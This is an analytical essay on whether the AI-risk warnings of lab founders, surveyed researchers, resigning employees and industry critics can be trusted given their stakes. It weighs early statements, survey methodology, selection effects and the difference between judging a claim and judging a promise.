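Most people who argue about AI safety laws would gain or lose something if those laws passed, including the executives who ask for them, the investors who oppose them and, to a smaller degree, the researchers both sides quote. Their statements are easier to weigh if they made them before they had anything to gain, or gave something up to make them.

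### What the founders said early on

In October 2013 Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. He and four others met to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit trying to work out how to make superhuman AI safe. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy, called the meeting. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he says that he, Amodei and the computer science student Jacob Steinhardt often complained to one another that MIRI's strategy was bad.

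As Alexander says in citing this conversation, Amodei was discussing the danger long before he had a company, but he mostly argued the less worried side. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that is built to increase the number of smiling faces and so covers the universe with them. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions.

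By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. In the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he saw no reason in principle why advanced AI couldn't destroy humanity. He called this a "tail risk" and thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear in time. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm. He said he wasn't trying to slow AI down and might even be speeding it up a little.

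So Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Claude, but his worry has grown along with his stake. He now puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% and wants a law to slow the industry. His fear may have grown because it became useful, but it is at least as likely that it grew because AI became far more capable, since some people with no AI company to promote became more worried over the same years.

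In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he hoped to get AI labs to cooperate, and he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei's early efforts count against the idea that he thought of coordination only when Anthropic had a lead to protect.

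Amodei also told Wiblin that he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", but he has become extremely rich from it. In January 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with a fortune.

The other leaders' early statements came closer to their business interests. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI didn't yet exist, but Altman was running an investment firm for start-ups, and three months later he proposed the laboratory to Elon Musk. Musk had warned in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He had invested in DeepMind, which he said he did to keep an eye on the technology, but he no longer had a stake when he gave the warning, because Google had bought the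 company that January.

Demis Hassabis is harder to test like this because he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, before he was well known for his views on AI. His co-founder Shane Legg had discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in a doctoral thesis two years earlier. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to *Time*, the founders got Google to promise never to use their technology for military purposes. In 2025 Hassabis co-signed the announcement that Google was dropping its ban on AI weapons. The founders' concern in 2014 was probably real, since they asked a buyer for a restriction that earned them nothing, but it didn't determine what the company did once governments wanted military AI.

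### What surveys of researchers found

Alexander relies on researchers who mostly have no tie to an AI company to judge whether the founders' fears are reasonable, which the founders' early statements can't show. He uses the 2024 round of a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues. According to Alexander, more than half of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

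One version of the question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone could therefore give a high answer while expecting people to survive but lose control of their future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version in the 2023 round. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Other researchers in that round got slightly different wordings, and the share giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. So "more than half" is a fair description of one result but not a precise measurement.

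About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part, according to its *FAQ*. Those who did might have been unusually worried. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that the framing promotes the idea of an existential threat.

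AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though it doubts that the figure is so high. Suppose that it is, that all of these people would have answered below 5%, and that everyone else resembles the respondents. They would be 10% of 85%, or 8.5% of everyone contacted. If 55% of respondents answered 5% or more (an invented figure), the share among all researchers would be

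0.55 × (100 − 8.5) ≈ 50%.

A boycott of that size would hardly change the result, but a much larger one could, and the response rate alone can't rule that out. AI Impacts offers better evidence. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, a number that committed campaigners can't have produced. But this also means many of the answers were quick guesses by people who had barely considered the question, and AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts very reliable.

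An open-ended question gives a different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports for the same team at University College London that few researchers named existential risk when they could describe their worries in their own words. AI Impacts objects that only 4% of the people contacted responded, though it runs a competing survey and has some interest in finding fault. The two surveys' results are compatible anyway, because a researcher who worries mostly about other problems may still think there is a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe.

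Together, the surveys make it very hard to believe that AI companies made up the danger, but they don't support Alexander's stronger claim that independent experts are "just as concerned" as the companies' own people. A typical independent researcher in 2023 gave a lower estimate of the risk than Amodei does, and may not have thought about the question much. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

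People outside the field also take the risk seriously. Most of the national security experts surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the most they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, supported the survey.

### The three "godfathers"

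Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, took up the same cause that year. Hinton had worked for Google for ten years, so Alexander is wrong to write that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton's warnings hardly helped Google, and he gave up a comfortable position.

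LeCun isn't worried, and Alexander notes in parentheses that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Readers are presumably meant to discount LeCun's opinion, but Alexander spends the rest of the essay objecting when critics treat Amodei the same way. LeCun was dismissing the danger years before he started his company, though at the time he worked for Meta, which also had an interest in AI. If early statements count in Amodei's favor, they should count in LeCun's too.

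### People who quit

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him about $2 million in equity. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take the equity back. His refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post that more than 100 million people saw, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have vested after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

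Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI. If frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, as some critics believe, he could profit from his own warning. If it brings regulation and scares investors, he has reduced the value of his own shares. Critics would need to decide which effect they expect before using his shares against him. His new fame is another reward, though he could hardly have counted on it, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he is leaving the industry altogether.

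Coxon confirms the danger and said that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's defenders and critics can both find support in his testimony, but his view is more specific than either side's. He thinks the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure on them, though he did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. That is what self-deception would look like from inside, although it is one man's impression after four months.

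In the thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon also writes that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate what their leaders believe, which bears directly on the disguise reading. Nobody outside can check what he heard, but senior people publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, in a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a competitor, also said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety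 risk*.

Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI and left in 2021. He has no AI company to promote, but he isn't a complete outsider, since the testing group METR grew out of the nonprofit he founded after OpenAI.

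Mrinank Sharma, another former employee, said less about the danger than about the company. He led a safety research team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026, two weeks before the company dropped its pledge to pause. In a letter quoted by The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself as well as in the organization. He named no particular decision, so outsiders can't check the complaint. But he describes people who hold values and fail to act on them, which fits mixed motives much better than a cynical plot.

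Resignations also give a one-sided sample of insiders' views. Someone who thinks a company is behaving well seldom leaves with a public letter saying so, and someone who thinks the danger is nonsense can take a better-paid job without attracting much attention. Protest resignations show that some insiders are frightened enough to give up their jobs, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

### People who stayed

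The largest statement by current staff is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown, in case one ever became necessary. They included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Signing the letter probably required little sacrifice. An employee who signs alongside a thousand colleagues and some of the bosses runs little risk of losing a job, and the signatories were not calling for anyone to slow down yet. The letter is better evidence that concern is common inside several competing companies than that any signatory would sacrifice much. The signatories are also a small minority of the companies' employees, since Meta alone employs tens of thousands of people.

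At a company known for safety, staff letters and surveys have an obvious problem, which is that worried people go to work there. Suppose that 10% of AI researchers are very worried about extinction and that they are five times as likely as others to join such a company. Then the share of its staff who are very worried will be

(10 × 5) ÷ (10 × 5 + 90) ≈ 36%,

even if nobody's opinion changes after joining and the staff have no secret information. (These figures are invented.) A real survey shows how strong the effect can be. People who attended a public event on AI's existential risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023, although the wording and the date also differed.

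Selection effects make such letters and surveys poor evidence about how dangerous AI is, but they are still useful evidence about the company. If a third of the staff really are frightened, executives who ignore their fears risk losing them, whatever the executives believe about the danger.

### What the accusers stand to gain

The capture argument, that leading labs want rules protecting their lead, often comes from people with money at stake. Olson names Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the business leaders who have embraced open models. Both men's interests are easy to guess, but those interests don't all favor the same outcome, and the same is true of the other critics.

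| Critic | Possible gain if strict rules fail | Interest that pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Labs keep buying chips as fast as they can | A disaster could bring much harsher limits on chips |
| Microsoft | Cheaper models and less dependence on the leading labs | It owns a large share of OpenAI |
| Venture investors | Lower costs for the start-ups they fund | Some also own shares in the leading labs |
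| Trump administration | Economic growth and a lead over China | Voters would blame it for a catastrophe |

Olson calls AI one of the few reliable engines of economic growth this year, so officials have a political reason to keep it running. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes the administration's argument against slowing down: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This necessity argument deserves the same scrutiny as when an AI company makes it. The United States is a large part of the reason China is racing.

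Safety groups have interests too. Many employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free in their research and take money from donors who worry about existential risk. A group like that would find it awkward to say the danger was small. Its ties to the labs might also make it slow to criticize them, although several safety groups have been among Anthropic's harshest critics this year.

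Almost everyone who knows the subject well has a stake in it, so a reader who ignored everyone with a stake would have few informed people to listen to. It is more useful to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as an investor in AI start-ups calling for stricter rules on start-ups, or a safety group reporting that a feared danger hadn't appeared.

### Judging a claim and judging a promise

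Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Whether AI could escape human control depends on the technology and on what people do with it, not on whether Amodei owns shares. Other people can check the reasoning and evidence in his arguments as they could if a stranger had written them.

Often we can't check a claim and have to decide how far to trust the person making it. The speaker's self-interest matters then, but less than critics tend to assume. Suppose Amodei would warn of catastrophe whether or not one was likely. His warning would then be no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of one), so a listener who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% should leave it there, rather than lower it to 1% because the speaker sells AI. Similarly, Huang's reassurances may deserve no weight as testimony, but they are no reason to be more afraid.

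A promise is different because the person who makes it also determines whether it comes true. Whether Anthropic will delay a dangerous model depends on what its leaders want, what they have done before and who can stop them, and nobody can learn this by studying the model alone. The leaders' motives are therefore part of the evidence, and considering them is no more a fallacy than checking a borrower's record before lending.

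A true claim can also discredit the person who makes it. The Athenians, for example, may have given the Melians good advice about a danger that they themselves were creating. Newport makes this kind of complaint about Hubinger's post. He can accept that Anthropic's staff are sincere, and even that they are right, and still object that they are building the thing they describe. Proof of their sincerity makes the objection stronger, because someone who knowingly builds a dangerous machine has less excuse than someone who doesn't know the danger.

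Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by claiming that rivals would carry on if it stopped and would be more reckless, and by promising to use its position well. Outsiders can test the claim against what those rivals publish and release. To judge the promise, they have only the company's record and the word of people like Sharma and Coxon, who have watched it make decisions.
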